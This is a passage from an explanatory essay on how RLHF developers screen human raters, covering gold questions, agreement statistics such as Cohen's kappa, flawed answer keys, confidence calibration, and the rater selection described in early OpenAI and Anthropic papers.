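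The improved version showed gold photos frequently at first, paid bonuses for good scores, and displayed raters' current score at the top of the page. If a rater did badly on a gold photo, the next photo was also gold. The system blocked raters who failed three in a row and had a low average.

The basic version of visible gold therefore helped by only about two points, and the improved version by nearly six. It isn't clear which change was responsible. The extra feedback may have taught raters to draw better boxes, the displayed score may have made them more careful, and blocking may have raised the average simply by removing bad raters. Most of the additional gain was on photos with many faces. This fits the researchers' suggestion that raters paid more attention when they could see that a few photos were lowering their score. But the gain could also have come from raters leaving the job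 when they were about to give up on such photos.

A large share of raters in the visible-gold conditions also stopped after a few photos, which the researchers took as a good sign. If the weaker raters were the ones who left, part of the two-point gain came from selection. The comparison condition without visible gold had only 24 raters, and the statistical tests compared individual submissions, so a few raters with many submissions could have had a large influence. All the raters had already passed an Amazon quality check, so results might differ in a crowd with more spammers.

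Putting all the gold photos at the start effectively gave raters an entry test with feedback. The average score was as good as in the other conditions, but quality fell as raters completed more photos, as it did without any visible gold. Quality stayed steady when gold photos continued through the job, so an early test apparently can't replace later checks on a tiring task. The later checks don't have to be frequent, though. Over 100 photos, a rater would see 20 gold ones on the regular schedule and only 11 on the schedule that showed them often at first and less often later.

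Visible gold also lets raters object when the key is wrong. They can't do this with hidden gold, because they never find out that they disagree with the key. In *SemStyle*, raters successfully challenged some gold answers, and the researchers collected extra judgments on the affected items.

But feedback changes what the score measures. A rater whose score improves may have become better at the task, or may have learned how this requester likes the boxes drawn. Either is fine for training data that needs consistent boxes. If the requester wants an independent judgment, training raters to reproduce the key makes their answers less independent. Showing the answers also means the gold questions have to be replaced sooner, because raters then know which items were gold.

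### Recognised questions and borrowed answers

Raters can come to recognise gold questions that a requester uses repeatedly, whether or not the requester reveals the answers. Their running score on gold then overstates the quality of their real work, possibly by a lot. On yes-or-no items, a rater who recognises 60% of the gold questions, answers those correctly, and guesses on everything else will average 80% on gold and 50% on the real work. He would usually meet a 70% minimum on gold.

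Not repeating a question to the same rater, as Amaral and colleagues tried to do, reduces this problem but doesn't protect questions that many other raters have already seen. The requester needs to replace old questions with new ones, which is another reason to generate them by program.

Attention checks are simpler gold questions meant to show that someone is reading. Before the main task, Amaral and colleagues asked four short fill-in-the-blank questions in the language of the sources and gave raters three tries. This kept out automated scripts and people who couldn't read the language. In 2021, a correct answer was decent evidence that a human had understood the text, but it no longer is, because language models can now answer questions like these and many much harder ones.

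Nahum and colleagues found that an ordinary filter let through a lot of poor work even when careless raters were easier to catch. They used Mechanical Turk raters with at least 50 approved tasks and 97% approval, and asked them to say whether a short text was consistent with a source and write a brief explanation. The researchers read all 2,363 submissions and rejected 1,163 (49.2%), mainly because the explanation was meaningless, copied from the task, or at odds with the rater's own label. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, and the reported times imply about one minute and 40 seconds for the rejected ones.

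The 49.2% does not measure the error rate or how many raters used language models. The researchers cited two 2023 studies by Veselovsky and colleagues on language models in crowd work, and disabled copying in the task to discourage raters from using them. But most of the problems they found look like ordinary carelessness. A current language model would produce a fluent explanation that matched the label, so the same manual review would probably catch fewer bad submissions today.

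Even the approved work was poor. Three raters labelled each example, and their agreement was close to chance. Of the texts that all three called consistent, 37.9% were marked inconsistent in both the original and the corrected labels. Reading the explanations had removed people who made no visible effort, but many of those who remained missed the errors.

The language models in the study scored much higher against the corrected labels than the raters did. That comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers kept the original label whenever the models agreed with it and had experts review only the disagreements. The gap was large enough that a rater who secretly used one of the better models might have looked like one of the best raters in the group. Running GPT-4 once over 640 examples cost about $4.50, while the researchers paid $572 for 1,200 human labels and two small pilots,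 so raters had a financial reason to use a model.

If a rater may have used a model to answer, a correct response to a gold question shows only that the rater and their tools together got that item right. This may be enough for some requesters, because someone who needs to know whether a summary matches its source may not care how the rater reached an accurate answer.

Gold questions predict how a rater will do on the real items only if the rater handles both in the same way. A rater who uses a model for some items and guesses on others may do so in a pattern that the gold questions don't capture. If the gold questions are mostly clear cases, a model may do very well on them while making systematic mistakes on harder items.

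Assigning the same item to several raters also protects less against errors when the raters use the same model. A majority vote reduces errors only if raters make them independently. If three raters all use a model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the requester sees perfect agreement.

Preference data in RLHF is usually collected to learn what people think of an answer, so a label from a model is the wrong kind of evidence even if it matches the key. Disabling copying, or looking for unusual click patterns as Amaral and colleagues did, can discourage some raters from using a model but can't establish whose judgment a label records. Supervised test sessions would give better evidence of what raters can do alone, but not of what they do later without supervision. A correct answer also doesn't show whether a rater who relied on a model would have noticed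 if the model had been wrong.

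## Agreement with the researchers' own labels

Gold questions need an answer key, and in RLHF the researchers often have to write it themselves, because nobody can look up which of two chatbot answers is better. A rater's score then measures how often the rater agrees with the researchers. How useful that score is to a developer depends on whether the questions have right answers and how often the researchers' labels are correct.

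### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose a researcher and a rater each read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark whether each one breaches the company's content policy.

| | Researcher: breach | Researcher: fine | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater: breach | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Rater: fine | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The rater and the researchers give the same label on 12 + 72 of the 100 answers, so their raw agreement is 84%. A rater who marked every answer "fine" without reading it would get 80%.

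Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) recount in *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures. The correction uses how often each person gives each label. Both people in the table marked 20% of the answers as breaches. If they had picked those answers at random, they would both have said "breach" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items and "fine" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then

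$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

The rater's agreement with the researchers' labels was halfway between chance and perfect, which is a kappa of 0.5. A rater who marks everything "fine" when 80% of the researchers' labels are "fine" agrees with them 80% of the time, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters, was only 0.027. There were too few unusual answers to show whether the raters could recognise an unusual case, so the low kappa doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. For screening, separate rates for breaches and acceptable answers are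 often clearer. The rater in the table flagged 12 of the researcher's 20 breaches (60%) and passed 72 of the 80 answers the researcher considered fine (90%).

Agreement also depends heavily on the items. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers labelled hate speech from TikTok. Pairs of raters agreed on 56% to 69% of items about contested topics and on more than 90% of items about clear-cut ones. One rater's 85% agreement therefore can't be compared with another rater's 85% in a different project.

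### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that an item has two possible labels, one of them correct. The rater is right with probability $a$, the researcher is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

If the rater is right 80% of the time and the researcher 90%, they agree on 74% of items (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), so the rater looks six points less accurate than he is. Someone who knew the researcher's accuracy could calculate the rater's true accuracy from the agreement rate, but measuring the researcher's accuracy would require a more accurate answer key than the researcher's own.

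Errors are often not independent, and when they aren't, the score can rank raters in the wrong order. The table shows four raters who label the same 100 items. The researchers' key is wrong on ten of those items.

| Rater | Items right | Items that match the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| Makes 5 mistakes, all on items where the key is right | 95 | 85 |
| Copies all 10 of the researchers' mistakes and makes no others | 90 | 100 |
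| Copies all 10 of the researchers' mistakes and makes 5 others | 85 | 95 |

Suppose the researchers' key for a two-label task is wrong on 10 of 100 items. A rater who repeats those 10 errors and makes 5 others is right on 85 items but agrees with the key on 95. Another rater, whose only errors are on 5 items that the key has right, is right on 95 but agrees with the key on 85. A pass mark of 90% would admit the first rater and reject the second. Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it also measures agreement with the key. A rater who matches the key on every item has a kappa of 1, while a rater who makes no mistakes has a kappa of about 0.8 if the two labels are equally common.

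A rater whose agreement with the researchers' labels is higher than the accuracy of those labels must share some of the researchers' mistakes. If 10 of the 100 labels in the key are wrong, a rater who matches the key on 95 items has repeated at least five of those errors and is right on at most 95 items. A rater who matches it on all 100 is right on exactly 90.

Medicine has the same problem when researchers judge a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) reanalysed a study of a rapid COVID-19 test. Compared with a laboratory PCR test, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. But PCR misses some infections too. If it detects 90% of them and never gives a false positive, the rapid test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The rapid test must have missed many of the same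 infections as PCR, which the comparison couldn't count.

Obradović considers it plausible that two tests have a "tendency to wrongly agree" when they use the same kind of sample. A rater and a researcher may wrongly agree because they have read the same guidelines, had the same training, or asked the same language model. Obradović also notes that the usual comparison can't show that a new test is better than the reference. Likewise, agreement with the researchers' labels can't show that a rater is better than the researchers.

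Even a few errors in the answer key can distort scores on rare categories. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot answers break the policy. The researchers catch all 50 but also wrongly flag 2% of the other 950, which is 19 answers, so the key lists 69 breaches. A rater who catches 45 of the real breaches and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will flag about 46 of the 69 listed answers. She appears to catch 67% of breaches, although she catches 90%. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the formula for this effect, which applies when the errors are independent.

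Some projects' answer keys may be less than 90% right. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests AI systems on questions about hospital records, and outside raters found defects in 61% to 64% of the reference answers in one version. A defect doesn't always make an answer wrong, and the raters' judgments were also uncertain. When they rated the systems' outputs, the kappas between pairs of raters were only 0.36 to 0.49.

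### What counts as a wrong answer

These calculations assume that one label is correct regardless of what the researchers think. Whether this assumption holds in RLHF depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters play.

Raters who extend the designers' judgment should answer as they think the designers would. The designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong.

Raters who supply evidence can give the designers a reason to change their minds. Expertise matters when the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a statement is true. When it concerns what a community thinks, a rater can help by being good at sensing other people's views or by belonging to a representative sample.

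Raters with authority give the designers a reason to change the model even if the designers remain unconvinced. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. Only a random or representative group of raters can have this authority, and the developer probably has to consent to it.

The raters' role determines what a mistake is, and so whether researcher agreement can detect one.

| Role | What a wrong answer is | Is researcher agreement the right test? |
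| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgment | One that the designers would reject on reflection | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | One that doesn't match the fact | Only if the researchers have verified the fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | A false report of one's own view, or a bad estimate of other people's, depending on the question | No |
| Authority | One that ignores the question or stretches its terms beyond reason | No |

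Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' labels as a clear sign that the raters are in the extension role. When their role concerns community views or authority, he advises against using either agreement with the researchers or agreement among raters.

### A factual claim, a policy breach and an offensive joke

A researcher writing an answer key might confuse a painkiller's daily limit with its single-dose limit and mark a chatbot's correct answer about the maximum daily dose as false. A pharmacist who marks that answer true then loses a point for the researcher's mistake. Coyne uses medication doses as an example of evidence about facts and argues that designers know no more about them than raters do. Most raters probably don't know much more than the designers either. The package leaflet can settle the question, and a key that the researchers had checked against it would be a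 fair test.

For policy breaches, however, agreement with the researchers is a good test, apart from slips that they would correct if they looked again. Suppose the policy forbids "individual medical advice", and the chatbot tells a user with chest pain to see a doctor today. The people who wrote the policy decide whether that counts as individual advice. A rater's answer is right if it matches how they would apply the policy, even if she thinks the policy is foolish and would prefer a more sensible one.

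But policies often refer to facts. If this one forbids recommending more than the maximum dose, the researcher's misreading matters again. Coyne allows for such cases, saying that designers who want a model to follow an outside standard should choose raters who can track that standard rather than raters attuned to the designers. The pharmacist may therefore disagree with the researcher's label and still rate as the researcher wanted.

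For an offensive joke, the meaning of a wrong answer depends on the wording of the question:

- "Does this joke break our policy?" asks the rater to extend the designers' judgment, so the designers can say whether the answer is wrong.
- "Would most people find this joke offensive?" has an answer that a survey could check. If 60% of people find it offensive, "yes" is correct even if none of the researchers do.
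- "Do you find this joke offensive?" asks for the rater's own reaction. The rater can misread the joke or lie, but can't be wrong merely because the researchers reacted differently.
- "Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke?" asks for a decision, and two raters can reasonably decide differently.

Screening raters by their agreement with the researchers can distort the answer to the third question. Suppose 60 of 100 representative raters find jokes of this kind offensive and 40 don't, and the researchers find them offensive. If the screen removes only 30 of the 40 who disagree, 60 of the remaining 70 raters, or 86%, will call such a joke offensive. The developer wanted to learn what the public thinks, but the screen has shifted the result toward its own researchers' opinion. Coyne calls this kind of conflict between a project's goals and its methods "self-defeat".

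Real instructions often don't say which question the rater should answer. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne notes that a rater could take this to mean by the company's standards, the community's or their own. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. Unclear instructions also make a low score hard to interpret, because the rater may have misjudged the policy or answered a different question well.

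### Writing a key for subjective items

One way to get a defensible answer key for subjective items is to keep only the items people agree on. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models ignore a user's stored preferences when they don't suit the situation. A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court clerk. Three of the researchers labelled each case independently. They all agreed on 94.3% of the candidate preferences, and the rest were removed. The researchers had already cut the list of situations from 49 to 39, dropping cases such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right tone may depend on the relationship.

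This suits a benchmark meant to show clear failures. As a test for raters, such a key would measure whether they know widely shared norms, but not how they would handle borderline cases like the ex-partner one, where a developer most needs good judgment. The three labellers came from different age groups and cultural backgrounds, which makes a shared bias less likely, but they all worked on the same research project.

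In *Thomson*, a report on a language model for legal and tax work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) recommend a procedure that also deals with disputed items. Experts label the items independently, discuss their disagreements, and refer any deadlock to a neutral expert. The resulting labels become the answer key, rather than a majority vote or one person's labels. Labelling independently before the discussion shows where the experts really differ.

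This procedure can catch misreadings on factual items, like the one about the painkiller, but where an item has no factual answer, it produces a convention, like the starting point for warning signs in *RiskCueBench*.

### The case for and against

A developer is responsible for its model's output, which is a good reason to choose raters who apply its policy as written. Coyne argues that the extension role keeps responsibility with the developer, while the other roles spread it to some degree and might leave nobody responsible for harm. He also thinks developers have a legitimate interest in how their models respond to users, particularly in matters of style. The researchers' own labels are also often the only answer key available, because no outside source settles questions such as how cheerful a chatbot should be, and a new applicant hasn't yet labelled any of the same items as other raters.

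The hate speech study gives some evidence that one careful person's labels can be a reasonable standard. An independent expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and matched the majority label on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of the items where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed more with individual raters (average kappa 0.65) than the raters did with one another (0.47). However, this was one expert on one task, and agreement with the crowd doesn't show that the labels were correct.

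Screening raters by their agreement with the researchers' labels can exclude people who know something the researchers don't. It also hides the mistakes that the remaining raters share with the researchers, because inter-rater agreement rises once the raters who disagree are gone.

The accountability argument also works only if the developer is open about what its raters are doing. Coyne warns that a developer may describe its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while selecting them to reproduce its own views. The raters then seem responsible for judgments that the developer controlled.

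In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts set the standards for labelling AI responses. A largely separate group of experts applies these standards but isn't supposed to redefine them, and a senior expert decides disputed items. If raters keep disagreeing about a standard, the researchers take this as a sign that the definition may be ambiguous or the rating scale badly divided, and they revise it.

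Reviewing disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the rater and the researchers share. To find those, someone from outside the project would have to check a random sample of the items on which they agree. If 5% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The outsider must also not share the misconception that caused the error.

### What a faulty key does to confidence scores

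A rater who is rightly sure of an answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong. Suppose a rater who makes no mistakes says she is 99% sure of every label. If the researchers' key is right on 90 of 100 items, only 90 of her answers will match it, and she will appear overconfident by nine points. A second rater, who is also 99% sure of every label, makes the same ten mistakes as the researchers. All his answers match the key, so he looks almost perfectly calibrated even though 10% of them are wrong.

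When errors are independent, the best raters lose most. A calibrated rater with accuracy $a$ will appear overconfident by

$$(1-r)(2a-1)$$

If the key is 90% right, a rater's measured accuracy is 10 points below their true accuracy if they are always right, six points below if they are right 80% of the time, and no lower if they toss a coin and honestly report 50% confidence.

The same errors distort metacognitive sensitivity. The rater who makes no mistakes has no reason to be less sure on the ten items where the key is wrong, so her confidence appears unrelated to whether she is right. She could improve her score by learning how the researchers think and reporting low confidence when she expects them to disagree, but her confidence would then predict whether her labels match theirs rather than whether they are correct. A developer could separate the two by asking her one question about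 how sure she is that her label is correct and another about how likely the researchers are to have chosen it. Items where she is very sure of her label but expects the researchers to disagree are worth rechecking.

On subjective items, the meaning of a confidence rating depends on the question. If the question is whether a joke breaks company policy, a rater who is "70% sure" is predicting what the designers would say. If the question is whether most people would find the joke offensive, 70% should mean a 70% chance that a majority would, but the rater may mean that 70% of people would. If the question is whether the chatbot should be able to tell the joke, the rater may only be reporting how firmly they hold their opinion. In that case, they can't be overconfident or underconfident, because there is no correct answer to compare the rating with.

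## How AI developers have selected their raters

OpenAI and Anthropic described how they chose raters in three early RLHF papers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues followed with InstructGPT (2022). Anthropic described training a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). All three papers predate ChatGPT, so they may not reflect how either company selects raters now.

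| Project | What the developer checked | Whose standard | Cutoff | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | Speed, and choices between pairs of summaries | The researchers' choices | A minimum for each | The value of either minimum |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Flagging sensitive text, ranking outputs, writing answers, self-assessment | The researchers' labels and scores, except for the self-assessment | About 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing | The number of candidates and of test questions |
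| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | How well raters wrote and how varied their conversations were | The researchers' impressions | None stated | Any check of the labels before the researchers used them |

### OpenAI's summary raters

An earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers considered fairly poor. The raters preferred summaries that copied text from the original and often disagreed with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to avoid this. They aimed to produce short summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and hired raters because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, the raters were extending the designers' judgment, so it made sense to test their judgments against the researchers'.

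The researchers began by comparing many pairs of summaries themselves. They hired a few raters, discussed their disagreements with them, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The new raters came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and started with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who met minimum levels of speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

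This was a qualification test that included feedback. The paper doesn't say whether the agreement score included pairs raters judged before they got any feedback. If it did, some raters may have failed because of early misunderstandings they had since corrected.

The speed requirement is also unusual, because other projects treat fast answers as a sign of carelessness. OpenAI paid by the hour, so slow raters cost more per label. A minimum speed saves money, but it may have excluded some of the most careful raters.

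In the main work, raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, which the researchers found revealed ambiguities that a rater might miss after reading it. Raters then compared the two summaries. Most pairs went to only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these shared questions as a rough measure of quality and showed raters where they had disagreed with others. A rater who judged 1,000 pairs would have 100 to 200 shared ones, enough to estimate their agreement with other raters to within about six to nine percentage points.

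The researchers also occasionally labelled pairs themselves to check individual raters, and fired the lowest performers. To check whether the whole group's standards were changing, they kept including pairs that compared an early model's summary with one written by a person. The share of raters who preferred the model's summary stayed roughly constant. This check is a useful addition to inter-rater agreement, which can stay high even if everyone's standards change together.

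### How well the raters matched the researchers

When comparing two summaries by the same model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points, so the difference could easily be chance. The results suggest that the raters had learned to apply the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers did.

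| Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Raters with researchers, summaries from one model | 77% |
| Researchers with one another, summaries from the same model | 73% |
| Raters with researchers, estimate for all training data | 73% |
| Raters with one another, training data | 72% |
| Majority of three raters with researchers, part of the training data | 77% |
| Researchers with one another after discussing the pair | about 95% |

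In the part of the training data where enough raters had judged the same pairs, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three raters agreed 77% of the time. A simple calculation suggests that this is about the gain to expect if raters made mistakes independently. Suppose that every pair has one answer that the researchers would choose on reflection. If two researchers agree 73% of the time and their errors are independent, each chooses that answer about 84% of the time. A rater who agrees with them 72% of the time must choose it about 82% of the time. A majority of three such raters would choose it about 92% of the time and would agree with a single researcher on 78% of pairs.

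The model is crude, since the figures come from different sets of pairs and people make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. It also can't detect mistakes that the raters and researchers share. But it suggests that much of the disagreement was random error, which extra labels can average out. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible.

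Agreement also depended on how difficult the pairs were. It ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest ones. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% to 80%. A rater who happened to get difficult pairs would therefore have found a fixed agreement cutoff much harder to meet.

The researchers may have reached 95% agreement after discussion because they pointed out things their colleagues had overlooked, such as a false detail in a summary, or because they persuaded one another on questions of taste.

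### The confidence scale and its threshold

Raters used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. When the researchers calculated agreement, they ignored confidence and left out pairs on which either person was indifferent. A rater's disagreement with them therefore counted the same whether the rater was nearly certain or had only a slight preference.

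The researchers used each rater's confidence ratings to look for a level above which they expected that rater's labels to agree with their own 80% of the time on average. The level differed between raters because people use such scales differently.

In the table's invented example, two raters each judge 100 pairs that the researchers have also judged, and both agree with the researchers on 72. The middle of the scale means no preference, so there are four levels of confidence on either side.

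| Steps from the middle | Cautious rater: labels | Of which match | Bold rater: labels | Of which match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 40 | 33 |

The cautious rater's labels at two or more steps match on 48 of 60 pairs, or 80%. The bold rater's labels at three or more steps match on 55 of 70, just under 79%, so only that rater's labels at four steps qualify. If the researchers had used a three-step cutoff for everyone, they would have discarded 30 of the cautious rater's usable labels and kept 30 of the bold rater's weaker ones.

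The threshold therefore corrects for how each rater uses the scale. Stiennon and colleagues used it to filter the validation set, the labels they used to choose the best version of the reward model. They did not use the threshold, or the accuracy of raters' confidence, to decide whom to hire or keep.

It would also be a poor way to select raters for the accuracy of their confidence. A rater who agrees with the researchers 85% of the time at every level of confidence would keep all their labels, even though their confidence does not indicate which ones are wrong. A rater who agrees 72% of the time at every level would never reach the target. The two raters differ in overall agreement, but neither has any metacognitive sensitivity.

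Because the 80% is an average, it also lets in labels near the threshold that match less often. The cautious rater's labels at two steps match only 73% of the time but qualify because the more confident labels raise the average. The threshold can also depend on very few items. If the bold rater had matched on one more pair at three steps, the average for three or more steps would have been exactly 80%, and 30 more labels would have qualified.

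The calculation treats the researchers' choices as correct, but researchers can make mistakes too. If each researcher has an 84% chance of choosing the answer they would settle on, as in the simple model above, even a perfect rater would match one researcher on only 84% of pairs, which makes an 80% target quite demanding. The target would be easier to reach on pairs where raters are confident, because the researchers probably make fewer mistakes on those too.

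Raters may also have used the nine-point scale to rate how much two summaries differed, although the question asked how confident they were about which was better. If two summaries are identical except for a spelling mistake, a rater can be certain which is better and should give an extreme rating, but many people would probably give a moderate one because the difference is so small. If one summary is much more complete but possibly wrong about who left whom, a rater may be unsure which is better and should give a moderate rating, even if the choice seems to matter a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues don't report testing how raters understood the scale, so this problem is plausible but not demonstrated.

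If raters used the scale in this way, their ratings could still have predicted agreement, since people tend to agree about large differences. The threshold would have worked for filtering, but it would have been more a measure of which pairs were easy than of whether raters knew when they were likely to be wrong.

### Dropping weak labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering doubtful labels out of the training data generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing raters who agreed less with the researchers didn't help either.

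One reason may be that hesitant labels still carry some information. In the example above, the cautious rater's least confident labels match the researchers' labels 60% of the time, which is better than chance. These labels also tend to come from pairs of summaries that are close in quality. Without them, the reward model trains mostly on obvious differences, although it will later have to score outputs that differ only slightly. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), another study of summarisation, supports this explanation, finding that reward models were more accurate when the training data included pairs with varying levels of agreement among raters.

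The result for low-agreement raters is harder to interpret because the researchers had already rejected candidates who failed the training and fired the worst performers. The remaining raters may all have been reasonably good, so the result doesn't show that the original screening was unnecessary. To test that, they would have needed to train a reward model on labels from people they had turned away.

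The accuracy of a reward model is also measured against human labels. If most raters preferred longer summaries, for example, a model that had learned this preference would score well. Measured accuracy could then rise when the few raters without the bias were removed and fall when some of those with it were removed.

### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT raters

InstructGPT had to handle many kinds of request, including some on controversial topics. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who could recognise potentially harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They recruited candidates through Upwork and Scale AI and assessed them in four ways:

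- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and outputs could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were violent, sexual or political. The researchers compared the answers with their own labels.
- **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
- **Writing answers.** Candidates responded to a few prompts that needed a delicate answer. The researchers scored each response from 1 to 7 and calculated an average for each candidate.
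- **Self-assessment.** Candidates answered the question, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. They made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised data, which would have reduced some kinds of favouritism. But without a fixed rule, someone else looking at the same scores could have chosen a different group.

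The 75% cutoff is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions there were. A candidate who agrees with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run would pass a test of 20 yes-or-no comparisons about 42% of the time, but a test of 100 only about 16% of the time.

A candidate who flagged nothing would also reach 75% if a quarter of the test items were sensitive. Raters marked about 7% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training data as sensitive. OpenAI probably included a higher proportion of sensitive items in the test, since it built the test for this purpose, but the paper doesn't give the figure.

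For rankings, 75% may have been a high threshold, because OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs in the summary project. The tasks were different, but some of the researchers might well have failed the test if a colleague had written the answer key.

OpenAI also changed its standard for a good ranking during the project. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A candidate who always preferred a polite refusal to clear instructions for something dangerous would disagree with an answer key based on the training priorities and agree with one based on the evaluation priorities. The paper doesn't say which priorities the researchers used when they ranked the test outputs.

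### What the self-assessment could show

OpenAI used the self-assessment question to assemble a team that could recognise sensitive content about many different groups. It asked about topics and cultures because, for legal reasons, it couldn't choose contractors by their demographic characteristics.

This was the only part of the test that asked candidates to judge their own abilities, but it didn't measure how accurate their confidence was. Candidates reported which topics they were comfortable with, and a person can be comfortable with a topic and bad at it. Someone who grew up hearing a slur used as a joke might feel comfortable with the topic and fail to flag the slur. Candidates also had a reason to name as many topics as they could, because they wanted the job. They gave no probabilities that the researchers could have compared with results.

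Ouyang and colleagues don't report comparing these answers with the candidates' performance. As a first check, they could have grouped the items in their own flagging test by topic and looked at whether candidates did better on the topics they had named. That would have required many more items than a typical entry test has. Without such a check, the answers show only which topics candidates were willing to claim.

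In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI mentioned only a screening test for aptitude in identifying and responding to sensitive prompts. That description covers the flagging and writing exercises but not the ranking test, the self-assessment or the subjective final choice. OpenAI disclosed only in the paper's appendix that it had also selected raters for agreeing with its researchers about quality.

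### Screened and unscreened raters compared

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. The researchers used this group to check whether InstructGPT's outputs also appealed to people who hadn't produced any of its training data.

The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and the screened raters 72.6%. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the difference is probably real. This would be a disappointing result if the test had been meant to find people who give consistent answers.

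But OpenAI wanted people who notice different kinds of sensitive content, and such people may well disagree more. A rater who recognises an insult to a particular religious group will rank an output differently from colleagues who miss it. One group may also have judged harder outputs than the other. The screened raters were no more consistent than the unscreened group, but the comparison can't show which group's judgments were better.

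The raters were also fairly similar in age and origin. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 75% were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Young raters can still recognise content that offends older people, but saying they are comfortable doing so is weak evidence that they will.

### Anthropic chose good writers

Anthropic's raters talked with a model. At each turn, the model gave two responses, and the rater chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

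Anthropic assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would be better judges of its responses. It therefore checked samples of raters' writing, which was easier than checking their labels. It started with Mechanical Turk raters in the United States who had Amazon's Masters badge. It had also tried raters from other countries and without the badge, but found their work much worse in informal checks.

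Anthropic evaluated the roughly 20 prolific raters who provided about 80% of the data at that stage. It judged them mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and continued working with those it liked. It banned a small number of others for very poor work. Later it also hired raters through Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

The datasets eventually contained about 162,000 comparisons. If 20 people had supplied 80% of them, each would have made about 6,500 choices on average. Anthropic hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking, but so few raters offer limited protection against individual habits. If one of them had always chosen the longer response, that habit would have affected about 4% of the data.

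Anthropic did not measure agreement between its researchers and raters until afterwards. On about 320 comparisons, they agreed about 63% of the time on average, which the researchers called poor compared with OpenAI's results. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were unusually difficult, because their preference model (their name for the reward model) also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

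Anthropic had largely let the raters decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful, so low agreement with its researchers doesn't necessarily mean that the raters did badly. By Coyne's account, agreement with researchers is therefore a doubtful test on questions of taste, but a reasonable one on questions of fact if the researchers have checked the answers.

The raters were clearly weak at checking facts. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to check much, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Trying a link takes a few seconds and no expertise, but Anthropic had selected raters for their writing and conversation, and someone can be good at both without checking sources.

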